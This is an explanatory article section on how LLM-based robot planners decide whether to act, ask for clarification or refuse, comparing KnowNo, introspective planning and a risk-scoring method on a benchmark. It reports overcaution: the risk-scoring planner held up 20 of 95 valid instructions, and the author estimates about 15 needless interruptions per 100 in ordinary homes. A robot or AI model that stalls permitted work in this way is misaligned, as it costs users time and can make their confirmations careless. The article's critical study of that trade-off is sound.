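KnowNo asked about more than half of the clear instructions. Its over-stepping rate looks bad partly because it acted without asking on only 22.5% of instructions. Its confident mistakes affected about 8% of all instructions, about the same as for introspective planning with conformal prediction. Adding explanations to conformal prediction thus mainly removed needless questions.

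Introspective planning alone did best on every measure of error, but it has no guarantee. The comparison is slightly unfair to the versions with conformal prediction, because their threshold was set to allow 15% errors. A stricter target would have reduced the errors but led to more questions.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't distinguish between types of uncertainty, though the type affects what the robot should do next. If the robot doesn't know which mug the user means, it should ask, but if it doesn't know whether there is a dishwasher, it can often look for one.

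### Three reasons not to go ahead

Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak (2026), in *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning*, separate three problems before any planning starts. A language model compares the user's instruction with a map of the home and gives each problem a score from 0 to 1:

- *ambiguity* (s_a), as in "Go to the chair" when there are several;
- *hallucination* (s_h), as in "Go to the piano" when there is none;
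- *semantic conflict* (s_c), as in a request to go to the refrigerator in the bedroom when the refrigerator is in the kitchen.

Here "hallucination" describes the user's instruction, not the model's output.

The software combines the scores into an overall risk,

R = 0.3 · s_a + 0.4 · s_h + 0.3 · s_c.

It goes ahead if *R* is at most 0.3, asks for clarification up to 0.7 and refuses above that. Separate limits on each score take priority. Suppose a user sends the robot to the dishwasher in the second kitchen and the scores are 0, 0.9 and 0. *R* is 0.36, so it would normally ask for clarification. But a hallucination score above 0.8 always leads to a refusal, so the robot reports that there is no dishwasher.

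Sobczak and colleagues tested this on TRUST-NAV, their set of 206 instructions for one simulated apartment. The table shows how often each method correctly chose to go ahead, ask or refuse. All the methods used GPT-5.4-mini.

| Instructions | Simple planner | Planner with map search | Risk scores first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, one destination (34) | 97.1% | 100.0% | 91.2% |
| Valid, several destinations (61) | 93.4% | 78.7% | 72.1% |
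| Ambiguous (41) | 78.0% | 58.5% | 87.8% |
| Absent object or room (40) | 67.5% | 92.5% | 82.5% |
| Semantic conflict (30) | 86.7% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| All (206) | 85.0% | 82.0% | 84.0% |

The risk scores helped most with ambiguity and conflicts. Searching the map was the best way to detect absent objects, which is the problem in the second kitchen. A lookup can show whether the map contains a piano, so a separate risk estimate adds less information.

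The risk scores led to the right decision on 13 more of the 111 problematic instructions than the simple planner did. But they also held up 20 of the 95 valid instructions, while the simple planner held up 5. More than half of TRUST-NAV's instructions are problematic, which is probably a far higher share than in a home. If only 5 of every 100 instructions were problematic, the risk scores would prevent fewer than one wrong decision and cause about 15 extra needless interruptions. Some of the prevented errors would also be minor, since asking about the missing piano counts as wrong when the expected response is a refusal.

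### When a question is worth the interruption

Whether 15 interruptions are too many depends on what they prevent. Let *p* be the probability that the robot's best option is right, *L* the cost of a mistake and *c* the cost of a question. Asking is worthwhile if

(1 − p) · L > c.

Suppose the robot is 90% sure that the user means the blue mug, and asking would take ten seconds of the user's time. If washing the wrong mug would waste a minute, the expected loss from going ahead is six seconds, so the robot shouldn't ask. If the blue mug is hand-painted and ruining it would be as bad as losing an hour, the expected loss is six minutes, so it should ask.

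KnowNo's threshold limits how often the robot is wrong, regardless of how much each mistake matters. If the confidence values were the same for both mugs, the robot would ask about both or neither. Designers could set a stricter error target for actions that are hard to undo than for those that are easy to undo, though each group would need its own example tasks.

Too many questions can also make the answers less reliable. A person who has repeatedly confirmed the obvious may start saying yes without listening, and KnowNo's guarantee depends on correct answers. When the robot needs to locate the mug, it can often open the cupboard instead of asking.
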